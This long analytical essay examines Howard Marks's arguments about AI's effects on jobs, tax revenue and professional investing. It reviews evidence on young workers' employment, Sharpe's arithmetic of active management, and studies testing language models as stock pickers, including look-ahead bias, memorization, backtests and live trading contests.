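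There are also signs of the new jobs the optimists expect. Esposito and Zhang cite figures from Revelio Labs, which analyses data from workers' profiles. The number of people in AI-related roles had grown by 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% for all other roles. Firms that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than those that had not, though growing firms may be quicker to adopt it. In the most exposed occupations, however, Revelio Labs put the employment gap in August 2026 at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages.

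*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared seven ways of predicting which occupations AI will affect and found that they differ markedly. But the newer ones agree that physical work is less exposed, which supports Marks's advice to consider becoming a plumber or an electrician.

### Where the experts will come from

Marks's question about juniors looks better founded now than when he asked it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentors. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Employers seem to want more experienced workers but are hiring fewer of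 the young people who could gain that experience.

No single employer has much reason to prevent a shortage of experts. A bank that spends five years training an analyst may lose her to a competitor that trained nobody, and the shortage might not appear for ten or twenty years.

AI could also make training faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* cites a large study of customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers', apparently by passing on the best workers' methods. But a novice who gives better answers with an assistant hasn't necessarily learned to judge when the assistant is wrong, the skill Marks thinks will become scarce.

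### Purpose without a job

Some optimists told Marks that people won't have to work in the future, which they considered good news. He replied that he couldn't imagine this being good for society. He wrote in December that a job gives people structure, self-respect, a productive role and the satisfaction of overcoming challenges.

His evidence was the correlation between job losses in mining and manufacturing and the rise in opioid addiction and early death. But those workers lost their wages as well as their purpose, and many lived in declining towns. So the correlation can't show what would happen to people who lost their work but kept their income.

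Retirement is closer to that situation, and many people enjoy it. But they have usually chosen it after a long career, and their friends are retiring too. A 23-year-old who has never found a job has neither advantage. Marks, who turned 80 in 2026, could have left the February memo to Claude, but he wrote it himself because he considers putting words on paper "a big part of the fun". A copywriter who loses her job can also keep writing, but she may have no one to write for.

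People who keep their jobs may also lose some purpose. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A programmer who used to solve problems and now clicks "approve" still counts as a success in employment statistics, though she may not see it that way.

### The task force and the missing taxpayers

On 20 September 2026 Marks called for a task force to study how AI will affect jobs, taxes and government revenue. He asked whether AI, if it replaces workers, can also replace taxpayers. His tone had softened since he called the outlook terrifying. He said people should accept what they can't change about AI, and quoted his wife's description of worry as bleeding in advance, according to 华尔街见闻's *霍华德·马克斯：为改变不了的AI大势焦虑，就是“提前流血”*.

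Others had already begun to study the effect on jobs, so Marks's more distinctive contribution was his question about taxes. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) describes a task force on what AI means for employment and inflation. The task force's three leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Microsoft executive and an economist on leave at Anthropic, so all have ties to companies that make or finance AI. Ten days before Marks spoke, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026) named 20 members from business, labour, government and universities.

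Job losses matter for the federal budget because about two-thirds of US federal revenue comes from taxes on human labour, according to American Public Media's *Marketplace launches “Robots Ate My Taxes”* (2026). When an AI agent replaces a programmer, the government loses the tax on her pay. It can tax the company's extra profit, but probably at a lower rate, and if the company passes the savings on to customers, there may be no extra profit to tax.

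In December Marks had expected governments to respond to job losses with a universal basic income, and asked where the money would come from when fewer people were paying tax. He described cheques for the millions without jobs, but a universal income normally goes to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to 10 million jobless people would cost $120 billion a year, compared with about $3.2 trillion for all of America's roughly 270 million adults.

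In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposed raising money by taxing AI providers on the amount of text their models process and the computing power they use. Revenue would rise with AI use even if employers dismissed workers before the AI companies made a profit. But the tax would apply equally to an agent that replaces a support worker and an assistant that helps a new one learn the job.

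## The argument that AI may invest better than most people

Many of the people who ask Marks about AI work in investing and worry about their own jobs. He answered them in about a page and a half of the February memo. He thought that AI would push out many investment professionals but that a few would remain better at the work than AI.

### The steps of the argument

Part of the argument is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Andrew Marks and his family lived with his parents for ten weeks of the pandemic, and father and son spent much of the time discussing investment. Marks (2021) described their conclusions in *Something of Value*. The February memo credits Andrew with the observation that "readily available, quantitative information about the present" can't be the key to superior results. The whole argument can be set out in six steps:

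1. Readily available figures about the present give no investor an edge, because everyone has them.
2. AI processes those figures better than people do.
3. An edge therefore has to come from judging what the figures mean, assessing qualities such as good management, or foreseeing a company's future.
4. Few people are exceptionally good at any of this.
5. AI will do it at least as well as many professionals.
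6. So AI will push out the professionals who do it no better than AI, as index funds pushed out active investors who didn't earn their fees.

Marks never argued for the fifth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Even if most people are poor judges of a chief executive, a model may be too. The advantages Marks listed are mostly about data and temperament. AI can absorb more information than any investor, remember it better and recognise patterns that preceded past successes. He added that it "shouldn't" feel fear or greed and was "hopefully" less prone to bias, unless it picked up bias from its training material.

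### Information that everyone has

Companies' financial figures used to be much harder to get. Early in his career, Buffett looked for bargains by going through thousands of pages of Moody's Manual, a directory of companies. He bought shares in National American Fire Insurance at a price equal to one year's profits by driving to the homes of farmers who had forgotten they owned them. By 2021 anyone with a phone could find a company's figures in seconds. Marks concluded that the market price should already reflect whatever a competent analyst or a computer could easily find in an annual report.

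But investors can all have the same information without all understanding it. A reply on Hedge Fund Alpha to the 2021 memo argued that once everyone has the same information, the next advantage comes from processing it better, and that this applies to more than fast-growing companies. Suppose a retailer mentions in a footnote that it now spreads the cost of its shops over thirty years instead of twenty. Its reported profit rises, although it has earned no extra cash. Every shareholder can read the footnote, but the share price may be too high until enough of them do.

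An investor whose model read every footnote of every company overnight would have an edge until rivals bought a similar model. Andrew's observation is therefore true of figures that everyone has already understood, and AI may greatly increase the number of those. Marks concluded more narrowly that people are unlikely to beat the market with such information, which holds whether AI gets the edge or nobody does.

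In 2021, Marks made an exception for panics, when forced selling can push prices far below what companies are worth. Anyone can see then that prices have fallen, but few investors have the cash and the nerve to buy.

### The fall in software shares

Marks cited 3 February 2026, when many software stocks fell by about 7%, as evidence that people absorb information slowly. Anthropic's coding business had been growing very fast for a year or two, so he asked why investors hadn't already allowed for what AI might do to the software industry. He suggested the causes might include attachment to old beliefs and "downright IQ limitations".

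The previous Friday, Anthropic had released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that some investors blamed the plug-ins for the fall. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters and the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18% in a day. Shares in its British competitor RELX fell 14%, their steepest one-day fall since 1988, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026).

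The serious rout that Marks dated to 3 February was already under way by then. A large fund of American software shares had dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, and its 4.6% loss on 3 February was its sixth daily fall in a row, The Edge Singapore reported. RELX fell 14% that day and closed at half its price of a year earlier, so most of its decline had come before. Some investors had evidently been selling for months, although their reasons may have had little to do with AI.

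The plug-ins were also news. Law Gazette said this was the first time the maker of a general AI model had packaged complete legal workflows that could compete with established suppliers. Even an investor who had followed Anthropic's coding business could have been surprised that it wanted to sell tools to lawyers.

A modest surprise can cause a 7% fall. Suppose a software company is worth $100 a share if AI leaves its business alone and $40 if AI takes most of it. An investor who puts the chance of the bad outcome at 20% will pay $88. If new plug-ins raise that estimate to 30%, the investor will pay $82, about 7% less, and both prices could be reasonable.

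Investors may instead have been wrong to sell software stocks. S&P Global reported that Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the market's "doomsday scenario" for software companies extremely overblown because many customers wouldn't risk their data on a move to AI. If he was right, investors were too quick to believe in AI's effect, which is almost the opposite of Marks's complaint.

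The fall in price doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because that depends on what the software companies go on to earn. Computer systems also helped set these prices. Marks wrote in 2021 that the industry spent billions of dollars a year on specialised data and on computer systems that look for mispriced securities. If software shares were too expensive in January, those systems had missed it too. Marks also gave no example of an AI model that had predicted the fall, so even if investors were slow, he had no evidence that AI would have been faster.

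### Judgments that used to be "non-computable"

In 2021 Marks wrote that successful investing had to depend more on "qualitative, non-computable factors" and on how the future would unfold. Five years later he expected AI to do this work well enough that many professionals would lose their jobs. He didn't mention this change of view, although it matters more to his profession than his discovery that AI isn't a search engine.

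He may have meant in 2021 only that such factors don't fit into a spreadsheet. A language model can work with many kinds of information that a spreadsheet can't. For example, it could read ten years of a chief executive's public promises and check how many were kept. This makes the missing fifth step plausible for judgments based on a written record, but less plausible for judging the prospects of a product that nobody has bought yet. Only tests with real or simulated investments can show how good the models' judgment is in practice.

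### What Marks thinks people will keep

Marks believes some human investors will remain superior because they are good at things AI may do poorly: handling situations without precedent, exercising taste, choosing the right people to do business with, and sensing risks before they can explain them. They also have *skin in the game*, meaning they stand to lose something if they are wrong.

His best example of a situation without precedent is the autumn of 2008. On the July podcast, he recalled that Oaktree had no historical data on the end of the financial world and could only speculate, according to 华尔街见闻. The firm reasoned that its decision would hardly matter if the system collapsed, but that it would have failed its clients if the system survived and it had not invested. So Bruce Karsh, who ran Oaktree's $11 billion fund, invested.

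A model could easily have produced this reasoning, which fits in two sentences. The reasoning leaves out a third possibility, that the banks would survive but a long depression would bankrupt the companies whose debt Oaktree was buying. In that case, holding cash would have been much better. Somebody had to judge how likely that was and whether prices were low enough to compensate for the risk, and it is harder to believe that a model could have made this judgment.

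Experience can also mislead people when something really is new. Marks dismissed cryptocurrencies in 2017. By 2021 he thought his habit of recognising past financial manias had probably been to blame, and he decided he didn't know enough to hold a firm view. Meanwhile, Andrew had bought a meaningful amount for the family. Claude admitted that AI is weaker in new situations, but people are too, so the admission doesn't establish that AI handles them worse than people do.

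Marks also thinks Oaktree has protected its clients by avoiding what he calls bad guys. He said in July that a conversation can make the hair on the back of an investor's neck stand up for no reason the investor can name, and AI doesn't have this reaction. This evidence is limited because Oaktree never finds out how the deals it refused would have gone, and some of the people it avoided may have been honest but awkward.

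Being trusted may give human investors a more lasting advantage than being able to judge whom to trust. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Oaktree was the largest creditor of an Enron affiliate, and Buffett, the second largest, gave Oaktree his vote. Karsh led the restructuring, which paid very well. An AI could analyse every contract in such a case, but other creditors might be reluctant to let it vote for them.

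### Whether an investor should be afraid

Marks counted AI's lack of fear among its strengths and, in the next paragraph, among its weaknesses. Both can be true because fear makes people sell at low prices in a crash but can also stop them from putting everything into one exciting company during a boom. The most useful investor would feel fear during a boom, when others don't, and still manage to buy during a crash.

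Marks feels this fear too. He said in July that he had read the same terrible news as everyone else in 2008 and had somehow overcome it. In 2021, with Andrew's help, he concluded that caution made him sell good investments too early, and he called fear of making a mistake "a terrible reason to sell something of value".

A computer can show restraint without feeling fear, because it can follow a rule for how much to bet. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. Someone who cares only about the average result will stake everything every time, because each dollar becomes $1.20 on average. After ten rounds, that person has a 0.6% chance of having any money left (0.6^10). Under a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, a bettor would stake 20% of their money each time, which makes it grow by about 2% a round in the long run.

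But the rule works only if the odds are right. If the bet wins just half the time, staking 20% shrinks the money by about 2% a round. Investors never know the true odds, and Marks thinks the trouble starts when someone is certain of something that is only 80% likely. Fear may therefore be useful mainly as a crude allowance for being wrong about the odds. A developer could give a model a similar allowance by limiting how much it can put into any one company, though this wouldn't help the model notice a danger that nobody thought of.

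An AI has no money of its own to lose, but its owner does, and can shut it down or lower its trading limits. Human managers don't always have much to lose either. A manager who keeps 20% of profits and shares none of the losses would earn an average fee of $10 million from an even bet to win or lose $100 million, while the clients would lose an average of $10 million. Skin in the game is a real protection, but it depends on pay as well as on being human.

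### AI's ideas and the people who check them

Marks sees AI as a source of hypotheses. He wrote that if someone asks for a portfolio that will beat the market, AI will look at the stocks that did well in the past and use their traits to predict the next winners. The prediction may be well reasoned and still wrong, so he wants people to check that it is reasonable before investing.

To explain where AI will go wrong, Marks borrowed a distinction from the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who said during the pandemic that people base decisions on facts, on informed extrapolation from similar cases, and on opinion or speculation. Suppose an AI recommends buying the debt of a struggling maker of car parts. The company's profits cover its interest payments 1.8 times, which is a fact. The AI expects the company to recover when car sales do, as similar companies did, which is extrapolation.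 It also assumes that carmakers will still want the company's main product in ten years, which is speculation. An assistant can check the ratio in a minute and the earlier recoveries in a day, but nobody can look up what carmakers will want in ten years.

Marks accepted that most people probably can't make such assessments better than AI can. But people who aren't better investors than the AI can still improve its selection if they reject a larger share of its bad ideas than of its good ones. If an AI produces 100 ideas, of which 60 are good, and a checker approves 70% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, 42 good ideas and 20 bad ones remain. The share of good ideas rises from 60% to 68%. The checker may be able to do this by knowing something the AI doesn't, such as what the managers said in a private meeting.

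One bad assumption can ruin an investment idea, which also helps whoever is checking it. In the November memo, Marks calculated that someone with a 60% chance of being right about each of four things (the economy, the industry, the company and the market) has only a 13% chance of being right about all four (0.6^4), if the outcomes are independent. When an investment depends on all four, the checker needs to find only one that is wrong.

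Checking can also make the results worse. If the checker approves only half of the good ideas and 70% of the bad ones, the share of good ideas falls to 52%. This could easily happen to a checker who favors ideas that seem reasonable, because Marks himself says an investor can't do better than the crowd without seeing something the crowd doesn't. In 2021 he wrote that successful innovations tend to seem absurd at first, so a cautious checker might reject the AI's most valuable ideas.

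Marks would leave the checking to superior investors, but it takes a long time to identify them. Someone who makes ten important decisions a year and gets 55% of them right needs about forty years to build a record that a coin-tosser would match less than 3% of the time, and the AI would have changed greatly by then.

### Index funds and Sharpe's arithmetic

Marks's comparison of AI with index funds is about who loses a job. He said in July that indexing had exposed people who couldn't do what they claimed, and that AI would expose more of them. But the two work very differently, since an index fund involves no judgment about any company and relies on other people to set sensible prices.

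Marks had already discussed this in *Investing Without People*, a 2018 memo on index funds, computer-driven trading and AI. Bloomberg's *Howard Marks Looks Ahead to Markets With Reduced Role of People* (2018) reported his point that the wisdom of passive investing depends, "ironically", on some people investing actively. Market Folly's *Howard Marks' New Memo* (2018) quotes his warning that prices could become badly wrong if everyone stopped doing analysis. The growth of index funds may thus leave more pricing mistakes for the remaining analysts to exploit. AI analysts would correct such mistakes, so a mediocre stock-picker who survived the growth of index funds could find AI much harder to survive.

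The number of investors AI can help to beat the market is also limited. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) uses averages to explain why. The market's return is the average return on all the money invested in it. Passive investors, who hold every share in proportion to its value, earn that return before costs, so the remaining money, which belongs to active investors, must earn the same average. Since research and trading cost money, the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passive dollar after costs.

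Leave the index funds out for a moment and suppose that the market returns 8% in a year, while investors who hold 70% of the money use AI and earn 9%. If r is everyone else's return, then

0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × r = 8

and r is about 5.7%. The AI users' extra return comes entirely from the others. If more investors use AI and still earn 9%, the others have to do worse:

| Share of money managed with AI | Return with AI | Return without AI |
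|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 9% | 7% |
| 70% | 9% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 9% | −1% |
| 100% | 8% | – |

The 90% row is unlikely to last, because the losers could buy an index fund and earn 8%, or start using AI themselves. Either way, the AI users would run out of people to beat. Sharpe wrote that managers who win after costs must hold a minority of the actively managed money. The table shows that his averages don't strictly require this, but a large group can win only if a small group loses heavily and keeps investing actively.

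When all active investors use AI, they earn 8% on average before costs and less than an index fund after costs. Some could still win with a better model or better private information, at the expense of the other AI users. In a video about his 2018 memo, Marks asked whether intelligent machines would all reach the same conclusions, and so perform the same, if they ran all the money. He hoped that people with superior insight would then be the ones to achieve superior results. His belief that such people will stay ahead of AI therefore predates Claude's tutorial by more than seven years.

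Investing better than most people may also be less profitable than it sounds, because Sharpe's averages weight investors by how much money they hold. If ninety small savers own 10% of a market's shares and ten institutions own the rest, and the savers trail the market by 3 percentage points, the institutions beat it by only a third of a point. An AI working for the institutions would have outperformed 90% of investors but might not have earned enough to cover its cost.

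Sharpe's equality isn't exact. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that the market keeps changing as companies issue and buy back shares. Index funds have to trade to keep up, and active investors can profit from trading with them. Sharpe had set this complication aside in a footnote, but it means active investors as a group can be worth paying for. CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

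Pedersen also argues that active managers help direct money to the companies that can use it best. If AI did this better than people, the market's return might rise above 8%. Investors in index funds would share the gain without paying for any of the analysis.

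## Tests of AI models as investors

Marks expected AI to invest at least as well as many professionals, but he offered no test of this. Researchers have since run many tests, on past prices and in live markets. The results depend on what the AI is compared with and whether its training data already included the outcomes.

### How well people invest

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, counts how many actively managed funds do worse than a matching index. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio reported in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (2026) that 67% of active funds that buy large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. The index had become easier to beat, because smaller companies' shares rose faster and a fund could own a few of them, but most funds still trailed it. Only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index.

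Fees only partly explain why most professional investors trail the index. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty report in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* that 67% of the large-company accounts that professionals run for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95% of American share funds trailed their index, according to Swedroe in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*.

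The other 5% are also hard to pick in advance. If results were pure luck, about 6% of top-half funds would stay in the top half for four more years (0.5^4). S&P Dow Jones Indices found in its *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* that even fewer did.

Private investors who trade a lot do badly too. The economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%.

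An AI that answered every question with "buy an index fund" would therefore do better than most people without analysing any companies. But Marks was writing about choosing investments, so the useful tests compare an AI's choices with the index, professionals' choices or random choices.

### Look-ahead bias

*Look-ahead bias* is the error of testing an investment method with information that was not available at the time of the trade. Even a missing time of day can cause it.

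*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a company that publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. A database that stores only the date matches the headline to that day's closing price, so a simulated trader buys at 16:00 on news published at 16:05. Wang tested a simple rule on data from 2026: buy a share for one day after a headline about better results or a raised forecast, and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% when the simulated trader had to wait for the headline and trade at the next opening.

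In the flawed version, 178 of the 444 trades were based on headlines from after the close, so nobody could have made them. Those trades earned 1.03% each and accounted for all of the apparent profit. The other 266 lost an average of about 0.16%.

Language models pose a further problem, because their training data can include events after the date being tested. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2025 to choose shares as of January 2020. It picks the video-call company Zoom over the cruise operator Carnival and explains that remote work is growing. Zoom's shares rose about fivefold that year and Carnival's fell by more than half. The prompt contains nothing from after January 2020 and the reasoning sounds plausible, but the model's training data included thousands of articles about the pandemic.

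In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much economic and financial data OpenAI's GPT-4o had memorized. Its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends, was October 2023. For dates before then, it could often give the exact closing level of a stock index or the exact unemployment rate. They also asked it whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, and told it to ignore any information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its training cutoff, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after the cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss, though there had been few such quarters.

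Removing names didn't solve the problem either. The researchers blanked out all names, numbers, places and dates in a transcript of the furniture maker Ethan Allen discussing its results, then gave it to GPT-4o. The model identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every blanked transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a correct "forecast" of something from before the training cutoff is equally consistent with skill and with memory, so collecting more of them can't settle which it was. A model that does badly when told to forget may only be imitating a worse forecaster.

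Newer models have the same weakness. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. *MemTrial* (2026) measured how much such memory helps a portfolio. When gpt-4.1-mini chose how to divide money between types of asset, its portfolio did better than an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month before the model's cutoff and worse by 0.10 points a month after it. Hiding the dates didn't remove the advantage before the cutoff.

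### Successes and failures on past data

The best-known early success was *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024). They gave GPT-4 balance sheets and income statements from 1968 to 2021, with company names and dates removed, and asked it whether profits would rise or fall the next year. With a prompt that made it reason in steps as an analyst would, GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for human analysts.

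Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a later study that counts against this. Its researchers altered the figures in financial statements and found that models' accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, so they suspected that the models' accuracy on the real figures came from memory. The result isn't decisive, because an analyst working only from the accounts would also do worse if they were altered. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had also tested their method on profits for 2023, most of which came after the model's training, and its accuracy was still about 59%. But a correct forecast of profits doesn't necessarily make a good investment, because the share price may already reflect it.

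A different kind of AI had much greater success. DeHaan, Lee, Liu and Noh built an "AI analyst" that used only public information to adjust the portfolios of American mutual funds each quarter from 1990 to 2020. The adjustments earned the average fund an extra $17.1 million a quarter, about six times the $2.8 million by which the managers' own choices had beaten the market. The AI analyst outperformed 93% of managers over their careers, according to *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (deHaan, 2025). The researchers were so surprised that they spent a year looking for a mistake, Walsh (2025) reported for Stanford's business school.

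The AI analyst was a *random forest*, not a language model. A random forest is a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their answers. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the researchers retrained it every year on 170 variables, using only data up to that year, so its training didn't include later data. But the researchers chose the variables in the 2020s, when they knew which kinds of data had turned out to matter, and a manager in 1990 did not have that knowledge.

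DeHaan and colleagues treat the $17.1 million as a sign of how expensive it was to make sense of public information, since managers who could have earned that much cheaply would have done so. This counts against the first step of Marks's argument, that readily available figures give nobody an edge, at least for the years up to 2020, but it supports his belief that AI processes such figures better than people do.

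Cao, Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result in *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine*. Their AI predicted share prices better than most human analysts, especially for complicated companies that published a lot of information. Analysts kept up with the AI when a forecast depended on industry knowledge, such as what a company's patents or brands were worth. The AI's lead also shrank as analysts got new data and their own AI.

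Language models have a weaker record when they have to trade. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) rechecked two trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares in the six months to April 2023, when holding the shares lost 20%. Li and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary broker's commissions and got gains of 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another, both still far better than holding Tesla. On Microsoft, where holding gained 21%, FinMem gained 13% with one version and lost 7% with the other.

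They then extended the test to the years 2004–2024 and more than 100 stocks. They included companies that had since failed, because a list of today's well-known companies would leave them out. On randomly chosen stocks, FinMem lost about 0.1% a year and FinAgent gained 4.5%, compared with 6.7% for an investor who bought the same stocks and kept them. On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than a buy-and-hold investor, 14.0% against 9.9%, but less relative to the risk it took.

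Most of those 20 years fall before the models' training cutoffs, so memorized data could have helped them, which makes their poor results more convincing. However, the models date from 2024 and were much less capable than those of late 2026.

### A rising market and good choices

An investor can make money without choosing investments well. A fund that keeps half its money in shares and half in cash should earn 8% in a year when shares return 12% and cash returns 4%. If it earns 9%, the extra point is its *alpha*, the part of the return attributed to its choice of investments. Researchers also subtract the effect of investing styles, such as buying shares that have recently risen, because anyone can copy a style cheaply.

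*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from leading American and Chinese developers. Each managed a million yuan in a simulation of trading large Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. The researchers replaced company names and dates with aliases, then asked ten models to guess the companies from the disguised data. None got more than 3% right at the first attempt, so companies are apparently much harder to identify from price data than from a transcript.

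Five of the ten beat the index, which returned 36.9%. The table shows some of the results, with the effect of stock-picking in percentage points over the whole period. The two columns can't be subtracted from each other, because only the first compounds.

| Portfolio | Total return | Effect of stock-picking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | +0.2 |
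| Chinese share index | 36.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 |

Nine models had negative alpha, and Claude's was close to zero. The winners' lead came largely from their style, mainly holding volatile shares that had recently been moving. They may have deserved some credit for choosing this style, but the test covered one market over 27 months, and the same style would probably have hurt their returns if those shares had fallen.

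The investment strategist Klement (2026) discussed this study under the title *AI cannot pick stocks*, which overstates its findings. Zhu and colleagues showed that these models couldn't pick stocks from prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them, which few people can do either. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 can't pick stocks. The models in the study had no news, accounts or other information about what the companies did, so it didn't test whether they could judge a chief executive or a new product, the ability Marks needs for his argument.

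Wang did give the models news, but showed them each headline only after its publication. Six small and medium-sized models from four developers traded 56 large American stocks in three periods: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The models made decisions once a week and paid realistic costs. Wang ran the test 91 times in all.

In the disguised runs for 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. Wang could not distinguish the alpha of any of the 91 runs from luck. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A rule that follows price trends returned 19.0% in 2026.

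Wang also looked at the individual decisions, which is a better test because there were 9,101 of them. Wang compared each one with choosing a random stock from the same industry on the same day. On average, the models were at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected with no skill. The shares they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

In another experiment, Wang gave two of the models headlines about the wrong companies. Their returns were 2.2 points lower on average, but the confidence interval ran from −5.3 to +1.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Marks listed the ability to absorb more information than any investor as one of AI's advantages. These models cited the headlines as their reason for 29% of their decisions, but would have done about as well without them.

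The AI analyst did far better with public information, probably because its developers trained it on what had preceded good returns. The language models had learned to write and reason, and were then prompted about shares. Developers could also train a language model on investment results, but there are few independent market crashes to learn from, and good decisions often lose money.

### Live trials

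In a live trial, a model can't rely on memory because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The most famous live trial is Alpha Arena, which the AI company Nof1 set up to find out whether a language model could trade with minimal guidance, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. The money was real, the models made every decision themselves and anyone could watch the profits and losses, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

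The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro to $5,445, Grok to $4,208 and GPT-5 to $4,126. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Protos's *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, a little more than ForkLog's figure implies.

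In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school began a similar trial with ten newer models, each trading mainly currencies with $100,000. After six weeks, returns ranged from a gain of almost 10% to a loss of 15.1%, as HKU Business School reported in *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Qwen came first again, though one passage of the announcement credits the best return to Kimi, another Chinese model. DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, came last. The school warned that six weeks is too short to measure investment ability.

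Six weeks is too short to distinguish skill from luck reliably. Suppose an excellent investor beats the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, and luck typically moves the result by 10 points a year in either direction. Over six weeks, the expected advantage is about 0.35 points. The effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of time, so it still moves the result by about 3.4 points. The investor would have a 54% chance of being ahead of the market after six weeks, compared with 50% for someone with no skill.

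Chance could also explain the gap between the best and the worst model. If ten traders have independent, purely random results, the best and the worst will on average be about three standard deviations apart. A gap of 25 points in six weeks would then be expected if each account swung by about 24% a year, which is ordinary for a single volatile share. Several of the models had also borrowed to increase their bets. If Qwen did win both contests, the second win could also be luck, since a past winner has a one in ten chance of winning a random contest of ten.

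The same model can give different results when tested on the same days. In Wang's simulations, two runs that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) also objects that nobody can repeat a live trial, because those weeks of trading happen only once.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models on live American share prices and on prediction markets, where people bet on events. The models that ranked highest in general conversation were not the best traders. The Hong Kong researchers found a similar mismatch between trading results and their own tests of reasoning. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four designs of trading agent, each with several models, and found that the design affected results more than the model did. How well Claude invests therefore depends partly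 on the agent it runs in, much as the quality of Marks's tutorial depended on his advisers' prompt.

None of these trials included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model in Wang's trial, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a training cutoff in June 2026 but is one of Anthropic's small models.

### Forecasts of unresolved events

Investors also have to predict events, and researchers can test this skill much faster than they can collect annual returns. They ask models many questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, and then compare the predictions with what happens. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes this as a way to test models on events that their training can't have covered.

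ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with ordinary people and with *superforecasters*, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. It scores them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

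In October 2025 the institute reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had already passed the typical member of the public. The institute projected that, if they kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

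A specially built system may have reached the level of superforecasters early. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater, reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their AI matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

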